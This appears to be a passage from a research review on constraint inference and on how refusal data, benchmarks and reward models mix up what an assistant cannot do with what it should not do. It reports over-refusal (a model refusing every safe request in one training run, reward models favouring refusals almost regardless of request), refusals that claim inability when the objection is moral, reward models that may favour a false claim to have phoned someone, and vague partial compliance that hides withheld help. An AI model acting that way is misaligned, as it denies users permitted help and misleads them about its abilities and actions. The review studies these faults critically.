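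A learner can also estimate a person's ability and values together. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) does this for robots that learn by watching people. In simulation, wrong assumptions about skill led to wrong conclusions about preferences, and estimating both together did better. The method could recover what users wanted even when they lacked the skill to demonstrate it.

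### Learning limits separately from values

Someone who never takes a seemingly attractive option may dislike it, or something may be preventing her from taking it. A learner that allows for only the first explanation will treat every obstacle as a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of constraints and beliefs that the model leaves out. For example, if the model omits the fact that a town has no buses, the town's residents will appear to dislike buses.

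*Constraint inference* looks for the obstacle instead. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows what the person values. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate how likely each course of action would be if nothing were off limits.
2. Find the limit that rules out the most likely behaviour without ruling out anything the person actually did.
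3. Add that limit and repeat, stopping when another one would barely improve the explanation.

The stopping rule matters because the limits that fit best would forbid everything that nobody happened to do.

In the noisy-choice formula, the learner removes options from C. Suppose it knows that helping in person has a value of 3 to the woman. The probability that she gives money three times in a row would be about 0.02 if she could also help in person, and 0.68 if she couldn't. The gifts are therefore about 39 times as likely if something prevented her from helping in person.

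Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 100 simulated journeys across a grid. It recovered most of the limits but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make anyway. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but also wrongly inferred three limits that didn't exist.

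Constraint inference can miss moral prohibitions because it can detect a prohibition only if the prohibition stops people from doing something they want to do. Most people have no wish to threaten a widow, so their letters would contain almost no such threats whether or not anything prohibited them.

Forbidding an act and giving it a low value can explain the same choices but lead to different ones elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two routes. The short route earns 10 points but crosses a particular spot, and the detour earns 9. An expert always takes the detour. A learner could explain this by making the spot off limits or by subtracting, say, 1.5 points for crossing it. If the detour earns only 8 points in another place, the learner with the limit still takes it, but the learner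 with the penalty crosses the spot because the short route is still worth 8.5.

A moral prohibition stored as a penalty could be outweighed in the same way. But a strict limit is a problem if the obstacle was only physical, because a limit learned while the assistant had no phone would still apply after it got one.

Learning limits and values together is harder because different combinations can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward function, however much data there is. Liu and colleagues call constraint inference "ill-posed" because many sets of limits can fit the same behaviour even when the reward is known. Researchers often prefer the smallest set, which is sensible, but it may not be the true one.

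### Physical limits and moral limits

Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that would be "infeasible or prohibited", and their method puts both kinds in the same set. In their main example, a general model of cars allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s², but a particular car on a particular road stays within 100 km/h because of the speed limit and within 4 m/s² because of its engine.

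*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's method. Liu and colleagues describe later versions in which a neural network learns a "feasibility function", which they define as the probability that an action is *safe*. An easy but reckless manoeuvre would therefore count as infeasible, so such a function would be the wrong measure of what an assistant can do.

The woman's gifts show why behaviour may not be enough to separate the two kinds of limit.

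| Helping in person is | Probability of one gift of money | Probability of three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Available, with a value of 3 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Available, with a value of −3 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Impossible | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Possible, but against a rule she always keeps | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The last two rows are identical because both remove the same option. More gifts would never distinguish them, and would distinguish either from simple dislike only very slowly.

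One approach is to observe people with different abilities. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) imagine a driver steering through a forest without hitting any trees. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a learner infers the region from which the driver could no longer avoid a crash, rather than just the locations of the trees. This region is larger for a car that turns slowly, because it has to stay further from each tree. Safe driving alone can't show which part of the region is occupied by trees and which part is due to the car's steering.

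They confirmed this in simulation with about 200 demonstrations for each of two vehicles, one agile and one not. The inferred region approximately matched their theory's prediction and was larger for the less agile vehicle. An agile vehicle that adopted the less agile vehicle's limits would avoid places where it could drive safely.

For future research, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the limits that they all share. In the widow's case, we could compare assistants with and without a phone. If none of them made threatening calls, but those with a phone did make condolence calls, we would keep only the limit on threats. This works only if some of the assistants have the ability in question and have occasion to use it.

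Violations also show which limits can physically be broken. A speeding driver is the best evidence that the speed limit is legal and not mechanical, because no driver can exceed what the engine allows. But Scobee and Sastry's method needs demonstrations in which nobody breaks the limit, so a single speeding driver would stop it from learning the speed limit at all.

Researchers can also design situations in which a lack of options can't explain an agent's choice. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether AI agents in simulated scenes follow unstated social norms, such as waiting or using a crosswalk. In each scenario, the agent can reach its goal whether it follows the norm or breaks it, so if it follows the norm, it can't be because breaking it was impossible.

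Punishment is another clue to which options were available, because a punished act must have been possible. Regular behaviour is weaker evidence. *NormGym* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms that it had previously inferred perfectly by observing other agents. This time, those agents also had a consistent but irrelevant habit, which never led to a sanction. The model still did well on most of the norms but got worse on the two about forbidden doors. In one of these, the other agents moved one step and then paused, and the model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses but missed the rule about the door.

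Other recent work aims to make constraint inference more practical. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the large number of demonstrations that existing methods may need, with tests on simulated vehicles and a robot arm. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, try to balance caution against reward when the constraints are unknown. They assume the learner can observe the rewards, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) likewise assumes a known reward. That is reasonable for a robot with a set destination, but much less so for a chatbot, because its developers are trying to learn the reward. Liu and colleagues list constraint inference for language models as an open question.

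### How far this applies to preference pairs

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes mistakes about which options the person had among the ways a model of human feedback can be wrong. Freedman and colleagues, however, studied demonstrations, where the learner has to guess what else the person could have done. With a preference pair, the learner already knows both options. Jeon and colleagues treat this option set as explicit, and the comparison gives no reason to lower a reward model's score for a third reply that the judge was not shown.

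The problem can return if developers also train the model to imitate the winning reply. Doing so treats a reply that beat one bad alternative as the best possible reply. If both replies to the condolence request falsely claimed to have phoned the widow, the model would be trained to imitate the more tactful lie.

A more general difficulty is that a reply may describe an act that was not available to the assistant. Jeon and colleagues need no special grounding function for comparisons between robot movements, because the judge sees the same movement that the robot makes. But when a judge compares two text replies and one says "I've just phoned her," the assistant could have written either reply but may not have been able to make the call.

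Suppose a judge assigns a value of 3 to a real condolence call to a widow, 2 to an honest reply that offers a letter, and −3 to a false claim to have phoned. The judge prefers "I've just phoned her" to the honest reply with probability 0.73 if they believe the assistant has a phone, but less than 0.01 if they know it doesn't. Only the judge's belief about the phone differs between the two cases. A reward model trained on the mistaken judge's labels would learn to favour the lie. If the prompts never mention the missing phone, a model trained on the informed judge's labels might learn that phoning a widow is bad.

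*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies a closely related problem. Two simulated people want a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believes that the robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. When they compare short pieces of movement, they often choose differently because they disagree about where the robot can go next.

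A common method explains such choices using only the rewards within each piece. Marklund and Van Roy show that this method can infer the wrong goal even when the person's beliefs are correct. They propose adding a separate term for how well the person expects things to go afterwards. With this term, the learner recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. However, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to recover the goal accurately on a grid of only 25 squares.

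Of these studies, this one is closest to the phone problem, but it involves no language model or moral judgments. Its method also relies on people seeing at least part of the outcome. A judge who reads "I've just phoned her" sees only a claim, and would need a record of the assistant's tools and actions to check it.

Learning was faster when the two path segments being compared ended on the same square, because the person's beliefs about what the robot could do from there applied equally to both and cancelled out. Comparing two drafts of a condolence letter is similar, since a judge's beliefs about whether a phone call was possible should not affect which draft they find kinder. Those beliefs could affect a comparison between a letter and a claimed phone call.

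## How training data record "cannot" and "should not"

A record of the assistant's tools would let a judge check the claim "I've just phoned her." The reply "I can't help with that" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the assistant can't make phone calls or that it refuses to frighten a widow. Developers' datasets contain many replies like this. A reward model trained on them can learn to tell the two reasons apart only if the request, the reply or the label marks the difference.

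### Sorting refusals by reason

Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) conducted the main audit of refusals in *Cannot or Should Not?* They started with a few known refusals, searched public training data for similar texts, and sorted the results into 16 categories. Two categories are not really refusals. They cover replies that comply and tasks such as translating a text the user supplied. The other 14 form two branches.

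- "Should not" has six categories: instructions from the developer, the law, dangerous information, intellectual property, privacy, and explicit or offensive content.
- "Cannot" has eight: a missing input or output channel (such as sound), a missing skill, events after the model's training, facts that nobody knows, gaps in the training data, missing context from the user, the lack of personal opinions, and a false premise.

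The "should not" branch covers more than morality. In one of its examples, a maths tutor gives hints but withholds the solution because the developer told it to, though giving the solution would not be morally wrong. Von Recum and colleagues considered a separate category for ethical considerations, which many of the replies mentioned, but dropped it because it overlapped too much with the others. A developer who wanted only moral judgments would still have to separate them from legal and contractual ones.

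The larger of the two human-labelled sets has 8,650 refusals. GPT-4o suggested labels for each one, and one of eight people checked them. For a smaller set of 501, four people chose labels independently and without suggestions. Agreement between each person and the majority of the others ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in 10% they used four or more categories between them.

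Much of the trouble came from refusals that give no reason. In the audit's guidelines, the sample reply to a request for shoplifting tips is "I can't help with that." An annotator has to infer the reason from the request. That is easy here because any chatbot can write about shoplifting. The reason is harder to infer when a user asks for the mayor's private phone number and the assistant replies that it can't help with finding personal contact details. The guidelines classify this refusal under privacy, but an assistant that would share the number if it had it could give the same reply.

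These figures probably make the distinction between "cannot" and "should not" look less reliable than it is. They count a disagreement over whether a fact was missing from the training data or came after it the same as a disagreement over whether the assistant was unable or unwilling. Many of the confusions von Recum and colleagues describe are between categories in the same branch. One extra label from one person was also enough to break unanimity, and at least three of the four people chose the same category in more than 70% of cases.

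The 501 refusals were also unusually hard, because the researchers picked them to be as varied as possible. They warn that neither set shows the make-up of whole datasets, and that measuring it would require several people to label a large random sample. In the larger set, 72% of refusals received a single label, but the annotators were checking GPT-4o's suggestions, and the labelling scheme credited them for finished items, not for second labels.

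The audit has a further limitation for studying reward models because its main sources do not consist of preference pairs. More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and most of the rest came from sets of instructions with a single answer each. The audit shows how chatbots worded their refusals, but not which refusals were preferred or which responses they were preferred to.

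### Refusals with two reasons

Von Recum and colleagues gave up on mutually exclusive categories because one can nearly always construct a request that fits several. Their clearest example is a user asking a text-only model for a graphic image, which the model can't make and shouldn't make even if it could. They also describe a request to calculate pi to 10^30 digits and show each digit in a frame of a video, which they present as a mixture of "cannot" and "should not". But they give it two labels, one for a type of output the model can't produce and one for a skill it lacks, and both belong to "cannot".

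The difference matters when the model's abilities change. Many assistants can now make images. If the only label on the first refusal was "no image output", that reason no longer applies, and nothing in the data counts against making the graphic image. One reason for refusing the pi request also no longer applies, but the other still does, and neither was ever moral. The threatening call to the widow needs both labels for the same reason as the graphic image.

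In the larger set, about 27% of refusals have more than one label, although some of these pairs, like the one for pi, will lie within a single branch. The audit's 104,000 artificial examples are less helpful because each was written to fit exactly one category, and the classifiers trained on them usually put nearly all their confidence in one answer. The better classifier matched the human majority 52% of the time, about as often as the best language model in the comparison and at a tiny fraction of GPT-4o's cost. That makes it attractive for labelling millions of refusals, but it would tend to drop the second reason in just the cases where that reason matters.

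### Datasets of requests to decline

Other researchers have sorted requests instead of replies. CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, collects requests that an assistant should not simply comply with. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 6,526 CoCoNot prompts. Of these, 2,596 raise safety concerns, 1,500 treat the assistant as a human being, 1,092 are incomplete, 1,049 ask for something unsupported and 289 have no determinate answer. About 60% therefore concern something other than safety.

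The Infeasible Benchmark covers only tasks a model can't do. In *Defining Boundaries*, Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024) had GPT-4 write most of it from a small set of handmade examples. It has 1,898 infeasible tasks, such as dusting a bookshelf, and 1,850 feasible ones for comparison. Zhang, Xu and Cai matched the two groups for length so that a model couldn't tell them apart by counting words.

The three schemes line up roughly as follows.

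| Why the assistant might decline | von Recum and colleagues | CoCoNot | Infeasible Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, body or output channel | Modalities | Unsupported | Physical interaction; virtual interaction; non-text input or output |
| Something wrong with the request | Missing context; invalid premise | Incomplete | None |
| Nobody knows the answer | Unknown information | Indeterminate | None |
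| The assistant is not a person | Missing identity | Humanizing | Self-awareness |
| It would be wrong or against the rules | Six categories | Safety concerns | None |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise infeasible tasks by asking how confident they were that each task was feasible. GPT-4 scored a randomly chosen feasible task higher than a randomly chosen infeasible one about 97% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, the figure was 86% when asked directly. So even models from early 2024 could mostly judge feasibility when asked about it separately. But Zhang and colleagues found that in ordinary use, models tended to attempt infeasible tasks anyway.

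These labels go out of date. The benchmark counts "Book a flight for me next month" as infeasible because Zhang and colleagues defined feasibility for text-only models without tools. An assistant with a browser may be able to book the flight, and training it on the old label would teach it to refuse for no reason. The same problem affects an example in von Recum and colleagues' guidelines, in which the assistant declines to multiply two six-digit numbers.

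The benchmarks that developers use to check reward models include few of the "cannot" requests. These benchmarks test whether a reward model scores the right reply to a prompt above the others. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took 450 safety prompts from CoCoNot and gave each one a reply that declines and three that comply. They left out prompts about modality limitations, underspecified queries, subjective matters and requests that treat the assistant as human, because people disagree about how a model should respond to them. This is a sensible way to avoid disputed labels, but it keeps requests like the threatening letter and removes requests like the condolence call. On these 450 prompts, a reward model that always scored refusals highest, whatever the reason for refusing, would get full marks.

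Two earlier benchmarks guard against that by including harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. One prompt in *RM-Bench* (2024) asks how to kill an enemy in a video game, and a refusal should score lower than an answer. But an assistant can fulfil these requests, so they test whether a reward model can tell harmless from harmful, not whether it can tell "won't" from "can't". *RewardBench* (2024) has a similar set of prompts. Where no model had produced a refusal, its creators supplied "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." This reply should be preferred only when the request is harmful, but the assistant is able to comply either way. None of the three benchmarks takes its safety prompts from the Infeasible Benchmark.

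In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) checked the labels in all three benchmarks and four others. They compared the answers of 114 models and flagged an item when stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with its label. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. One preferred answer in RewardBench 2 describes copyrighted content as "not within my capabilities", which presents a legal reason as a practical one. Their method isn't designed to catch this, because it detects disputes about which reply is better and counts two models as agreeing when they prefer the same refusal for different reasons.

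### When the rules ask for "can't"

Sometimes developers have asked for the ambiguous wording on purpose. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that OpenAI used to train its models to refuse harmful requests. They wanted to avoid two faults that vague instructions to human raters can produce, models that refuse too much and models that lecture the user. Their method works like this:

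1. Researchers write simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
2. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given reply.
3. A weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness.
4. The researchers fit the weights on artificial replies whose ranking they already know, aiming for the better reply to win by at least one point.

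For a "hard refusal", meant for requests such as criminal advice, the rules required a short apology and a statement of inability to comply. Judgmental language was unacceptable, and a reference to a policy, law or ethical code was undesirable. The ideal reply contained only the brief refusal. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives the same requirement more simply: a refusal "should state an inability to comply".

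In an example with invented numbers, the ordinary reward model gives 1 point to each of two replies to the request for a threatening letter. The weights are +1 for an apology, +1 for a statement of inability and −2 for judgmental language. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that, because it would frighten a grieving woman" earns the same 3 points, but if its explanation leads the grader to assign a 60% probability that the reply is judgmental, the score falls by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, to 1.8.

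In one of Mu and colleagues' examples, a model without the safety training responded to a question about how to make a bomb by saying that it "cannot and do[es] not want to" give such information and that its role was to provide safe information. They rated this a bad, judgmental refusal. The ideal reply was an apology followed by "I cannot help with that request."

Under OpenAI's rules, a refusal on moral grounds and an honest report that the assistant has no phone can use the same words. "I can't help with that" is also a polite way of saying no, and few people who ask for bomb instructions will conclude that the assistant doesn't know how to make a bomb. The rules also had a good purpose, since a lecture can be useless or insulting. But innocent requests that the assistant can't fulfil have no obvious place in the scheme. Its three types of response are hard refusals, gentler refusals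 for people at risk of self-harm, and compliance. The condolence call would presumably come under compliance, where the rules treat a refusal as a mistake.

Human evaluators compared the method with two alternatives on large models.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
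| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, but neither column measures whether the model had the right reason for refusing. A separate test on medium-sized models measured how many refusals had the ideal style. The share was 0% for the model trained only for helpfulness, 77% with rule-based rewards, and 94% with ratings from people who followed similar guidelines. Either kind of feedback can teach a model to give a bare "can't" if the instructions ask for it.

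The human ratings also went wrong at first. In an early run, the model refused every safe request in the test set. Raters had included a bad refusal for only about a third of the safe requests, so the reward model's training data had three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. These safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a refusal from a list of about 50 to every safe request and ranking it below the helpful answer. This taught the reward model when to prefer help to a refusal, but the fix included no cases where help was impossible and an honest "I can't" should rank higher.

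### What current policies ask for

OpenAI has since moved towards *safe completions*, which give the user whatever help is possible without the harmful details. In the April version of its Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some categories of instruction require "refusal or extra caution". In the October version, OpenAI (2025) changed this to "refusal or safe completion". For the threatening letter, a safe completion might offer to help write a firm but civil complaint. This suggests that the obstacle is the threat and not the writing. However, neither version of the sentence specifies whether an assistant that refuses should say "I can't" or "I won't".

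Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) addresses the point more directly in its passage on declining, which thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude need not give its reasons, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector" would be. If it helps only in part, it must not deliberately do worse work while implying that this is its best. Pretending to be unable to write the threatening letter would conflict with this passage, but saying only "I won't help with this" would not. From that reply, a judge can tell that the refusal is normative, but not whether the objection is based on the threat, the law or an instruction from the developer.

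Recent models' replies have changed too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by stated reason. Across the models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% claimed a lack of ability. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, as expected of a model trained on OpenAI's rules. But two of Meta's Llama models also mostly gave no reason, so those rules can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

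Two people sorted 100 of these replies by reason and agreed on every one, unlike the annotators in the 2024 audit. Li and colleagues made the task easier by using four categories and only harmful requests. They also recorded only the reason a reply stated, with a category for replies that stated none, so nobody had to guess the reason behind an unexplained "I can't help with that." The 1% therefore excludes replies that say "can't" without explanation. Because every request was harmful, the study can't show whether the same models would give moral reasons for declining a harmless request they were unable to fulfil, such as making a condolence call without a phone.

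The new style has a drawback that OpenAI's rules tried to avoid. Li and colleagues worry that moral criticism may shame people in distress, and they found such criticism in around 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, though they did not test how users reacted. A reply can state its reason clearly without condemning anyone, as in "I won't write something meant to frighten her, but I can help you tell her what you're upset about."

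User studies have mostly compared refusals with and without explanations, rather than testing whether people mind hearing "I can't" when the truth is "I won't". Li and colleagues report a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or redirected them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a chatbot responded had far more effect than the user's intent on whether people saw the response as ethically appropriate. If raters behave the same way, a well-phrased refusal may win a comparison even when it gives the wrong reason.

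*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested refusals worded as inability. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even so, in every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with hallucinations (answers the AI had made up) than with refusals. Raters with the same preferences might choose a false "I've just phoned her" over an honest "I can't make phone calls".

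## How reward models score refusals and moral choices

If raters prefer a false "I've just phoned her" to an honest "I can't make phone calls", a reward model trained on their choices will probably score the false claim higher. Researchers could check this by scoring both replies. They could check for all three confusions by scoring the same few replies to requests that vary independently in feasibility and permissibility. No published study appears to have done this. Existing studies varied something else, such as the user's motive or the training data, and mostly used requests that a chatbot can fulfil, so their evidence about feasibility is indirect.

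### A direct test

A direct test could use the two phone calls to the widow, each with and without a phone tool described in the prompt. For each of the four prompts, the reward model would score three replies: "I have no phone, so I can't do that", "I won't do that, because it would be wrong", and "I've just phoned her". Each reply would come with a record of what the assistant actually did.

| Request | Phone tool | Reply that should score highest |
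|---|---|---|
| Condolence call | No | "I have no phone" |
| Condolence call | Yes | "I've just phoned her" |
| Threatening call | No | "I won't do that" |
| Threatening call | Yes | "I won't do that" |

Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so the researchers would have to compare differences between scores for the same prompt. Let D be the score of "I have no phone" minus the score of "I won't do that". Suppose that without a phone tool, D is 1 for the condolence call and −2 for the threatening one. If the reward model favors longer replies, lengthening the second reply to "I won't do that, because it would be wrong" might raise its score by 0.5 for both requests. D would then be 0.5 and −2.5, still 3 apart. This comparison cancels any effect of a reply's length or tone that is the same for both requests. If the two values of D were about equal, the reward model's preference between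 the two reasons would not depend on whether the call was kind or threatening.

The replies should come from several sources, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from.

### The same request with a different motive

The study closest to this test is *Let Them Down Easy!*, which varied whether helping was acceptable while keeping the request the same. In one example, a user asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time. In one version the user is a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and in another the user wants jokes that can be turned against particular groups. The study used 45 such requests, plus 440 from an existing benchmark, CASE-Bench, that look harmful until one knows the context.

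Each request came with five kinds of reply:

- a bare refusal ("I can't answer that");
- a refusal with a reason ("I cannot assist with that because...");
- a refusal that offers something related;
- partial compliance, which is cooperative in tone but deliberately vague;
- full compliance.

Five widely used open reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored the replies. They tended to favour full or partial compliance with the 45 requests when the motive was good. When it was malicious, most instead favoured the bare refusal or the refusal with a reason, and several ranked the bare refusal first.

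Any chatbot can tell classic jokes, so "I can't answer that" is literally false here. The reply gets a high score because of what the user intends to do, yet it is worded as an inability. A policy trained on such scores could learn to say "can't" when the objection is moral, even if nobody wrote a rule requiring that wording.

The study doesn't show that reward models prefer "can't" to "won't", because the researchers define all three kinds of explicit refusal as saying "can't" or "cannot" and include no "won't" version for comparison. It also doesn't show how the models score "I can't" when it is true, since a chatbot could have answered all of the requests. The researchers could test this by adding a request for a text-only assistant to read the jokes aloud at a party.

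The reward models' rankings also differed. On the CASE-Bench requests, two models ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive, while others ranked it lower. A finding about one reward model may therefore not hold for another.

Reward models often scored partial compliance lowest among the ways of withholding help, although the 480 people in the accompanying user study liked it best. The researchers regard this as a fault in the reward models, but the low scores have some justification, because partial compliance hides the fact that the assistant is withholding anything. Users still rated it about as transparent as a refusal with a reason. On a seven-point scale, its transparency rating was 0.94 points below that of full compliance, compared with 1.10 for the refusal with a reason and 2.63 for the bare refusal. People evidently can't see what a vague answer leaves out, so their ratings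 are a poor measure of whether a refusal is honest.

### Rewarding refusals in general

A reward model might favour refusals without having learned any reason for them. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models, one for each combination of six language models from two families, three random seeds, and three sets of comparisons. One set compared replies for helpfulness, another for harmlessness, and the third combined the two.

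The models trained only on harmlessness picked the refusal in 97% and 99% of cases on two tests where refusing was the right choice. On two tests with harmless requests that sound dangerous, they picked the helpful answer in only 12% and 6% of cases. They had learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the request. So if one of them gave a high score to "I can't make phone calls", that would not show whether it had taken the lack of a phone into account.

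Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied an openly available reward model whose training data included the same dataset of about 160,000 pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and refusal. They then estimated how much each feature added to the score with the others held constant, both for this model and for an earlier version that had not seen the dataset. Harmlessness went from lowering the score by 0.85 points in the earlier version to raising it by 2.09 in the later one, and the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a text that scores 2.09 points higher than another has an 89% chance of being preferred.

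With harmlessness held constant, the trained model also tended to score replies that refused higher than replies that didn't. But GPT-4 Turbo labeled harmlessness only as yes or no, so the higher scores may reflect differences in harm that the label missed. The refusal label covers every kind of refusal, so the analysis can't show whether the model also favors replies that honestly say the assistant can't do a task.

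In 26% of pairs, the trained model scored the reply that people had rejected above the one they had chosen. GPT-4 Turbo also often disagreed with people, matching the human label in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training. Revel and colleagues blame ambiguous pairs for part of the problem. These might include requests that are both impossible and mildly objectionable, though probably not threats to widows.

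A benchmark can also make a reward model's handling of refusals look better than it is. For dangerous requests, *RewardBench* uses GPT-3.5's refusals as the winning replies because they were more varied and detailed than GPT-4's. For safe requests, the losing refusal is sometimes one short stock sentence. A reward model that gave detailed refusals high scores and that sentence a low score would get some items of both kinds right, even if its scores didn't depend on whether the request was dangerous.

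### Why helpful and harmless are different from feasible and permissible

Tanwar and Atanasova mainly studied what happens when one reward model has to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. The combined models often did worse than the specialised ones. Of the comparisons that at least one specialised model got right, the combined model got 57% right on tests of helpfulness and 62% on tests of harmlessness. These figures exaggerate the loss, because if all three models were guessing, the figure would be 50% with two replies to choose from and 25% with four. Small models that know little will therefore seem to have forgotten a great deal on the harder tests. But the combined models' scores were also closer to zero even when they chose correctly, which suggests that the two aims interfered with each other.

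Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons inside the reward models. They picked out the 10% with the highest average activation on helpfulness data in the helpfulness model, and did the same for harmlessness. Nearly half of the neurons in each group were also in the other, compared with a tenth for random groups of that size. Some overlap beyond chance is expected, since both models started from the same language model and some neurons are active on almost any text. Interventions gave stronger evidence. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Copying the activations of the shared neurons into the combined model pushed it in opposite directions, depending on which specialised model the activations came from.

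This is not evidence that feasibility and permissibility also get mixed together inside a reward model, because the two pairs of concepts divide replies differently.

| Request and reply | Helpful | Harmless | Why the assistant declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence call: "I can't make phone calls" | Slightly | Yes | It has no phone |
| Threatening letter: "I won't write that" | No | Yes | It would be wrong |
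| Threatening letter, written as requested | Yes | No | It didn't decline |
| Condolence call: a false "I've just phoned her" | Seemingly | Seemingly | It didn't decline |

The two refusals have nearly the same profile, although one is about feasibility and the other about permissibility. Even a reward model with perfectly separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness would have trouble distinguishing them. It might also score the false claim above both, since a user who believes it will be satisfied and nobody is obviously hurt. The study shows that training on two standards at once can weaken both, at least in small models. The same could happen with feasibility and permissibility, but testing this would require training reward models on those two judgments.

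### Moral choices and the form of the question

Other tests present a reward model with two acts and don't involve refusals. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned several collections of moral judgments into preference pairs and scored them with 27 models. Of these, 16 were dedicated reward models and 11 were chatbots trained directly on preferences, which can also produce scores. They examined five reward models more closely.

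Many of the pairs came from ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios written by crowd workers and longer posts from Reddit (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*). Its section on duties is the most relevant to feasibility because it contains excuses. One person makes a request, such as "Could you walk my dog now?", and another gives a reason for not doing it. The five reward models preferred the reasonable excuse to the unreasonable one in 86% to 94% of pairs.

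That looks like a good grasp of when a duty lapses, but the published examples don't clearly test inability, which is an obvious reason for a duty to lapse. The excuses that Hendrycks and colleagues print for not walking a dog are that the dog is sick, that it had a walk half an hour ago, and that the neighbours don't walk their dog. None of them clearly says that the speaker is unable to walk the dog. A recent walk makes another one unnecessary, and the neighbours' habits are irrelevant. A reward model could do well on such pairs just by spotting irrelevant excuses. The dataset surely contains some excuses about inability, since "I've broken my leg" is such a common type, but excuses are labelled only "reasonable" or "unreasonable", and there are no separate results for those about inability. Sorting the roughly 3,300 pairs by type of excuse would take little work and provide some direct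 evidence.

The same reward models seemed to fail badly on everyday morality. They preferred the acceptable act in only 48% to 72% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The 70-billion-parameter model with the best overall RewardBench score in the group scored lowest, at 48%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez traced the failure to two faults in the test.

About half of the pairs joined unrelated texts, because the long Reddit posts have no natural partners. Every prompt also asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, and the reply to be scored was a description of an act, such as "I broke into a building". Neither description in a pair answers the question, so a reward model has little reason to score one above the other.

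Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the short scenarios in proper pairs with two different prompts.

| Prompt | Accuracy of the five reward models | The 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the following action is acceptable | 39–89% | 39% |
| Asks for a description of an acceptable action | 96–100% | 99.6% |

A reward model that appeared to prefer wrongdoing was thus almost perfectly accurate once the prompt made sense. However, when a prompt asks for an acceptable act, a response describing a wrong one also fails to follow instructions. High accuracy therefore shows that the reward model can distinguish acceptable acts from wrong ones, but not that it would score the acceptable act higher without a prompt asking for one. Asking for an *unacceptable* act would help to separate moral preference from instruction-following, because a reward model that merely followed instructions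 would then reverse its choices.

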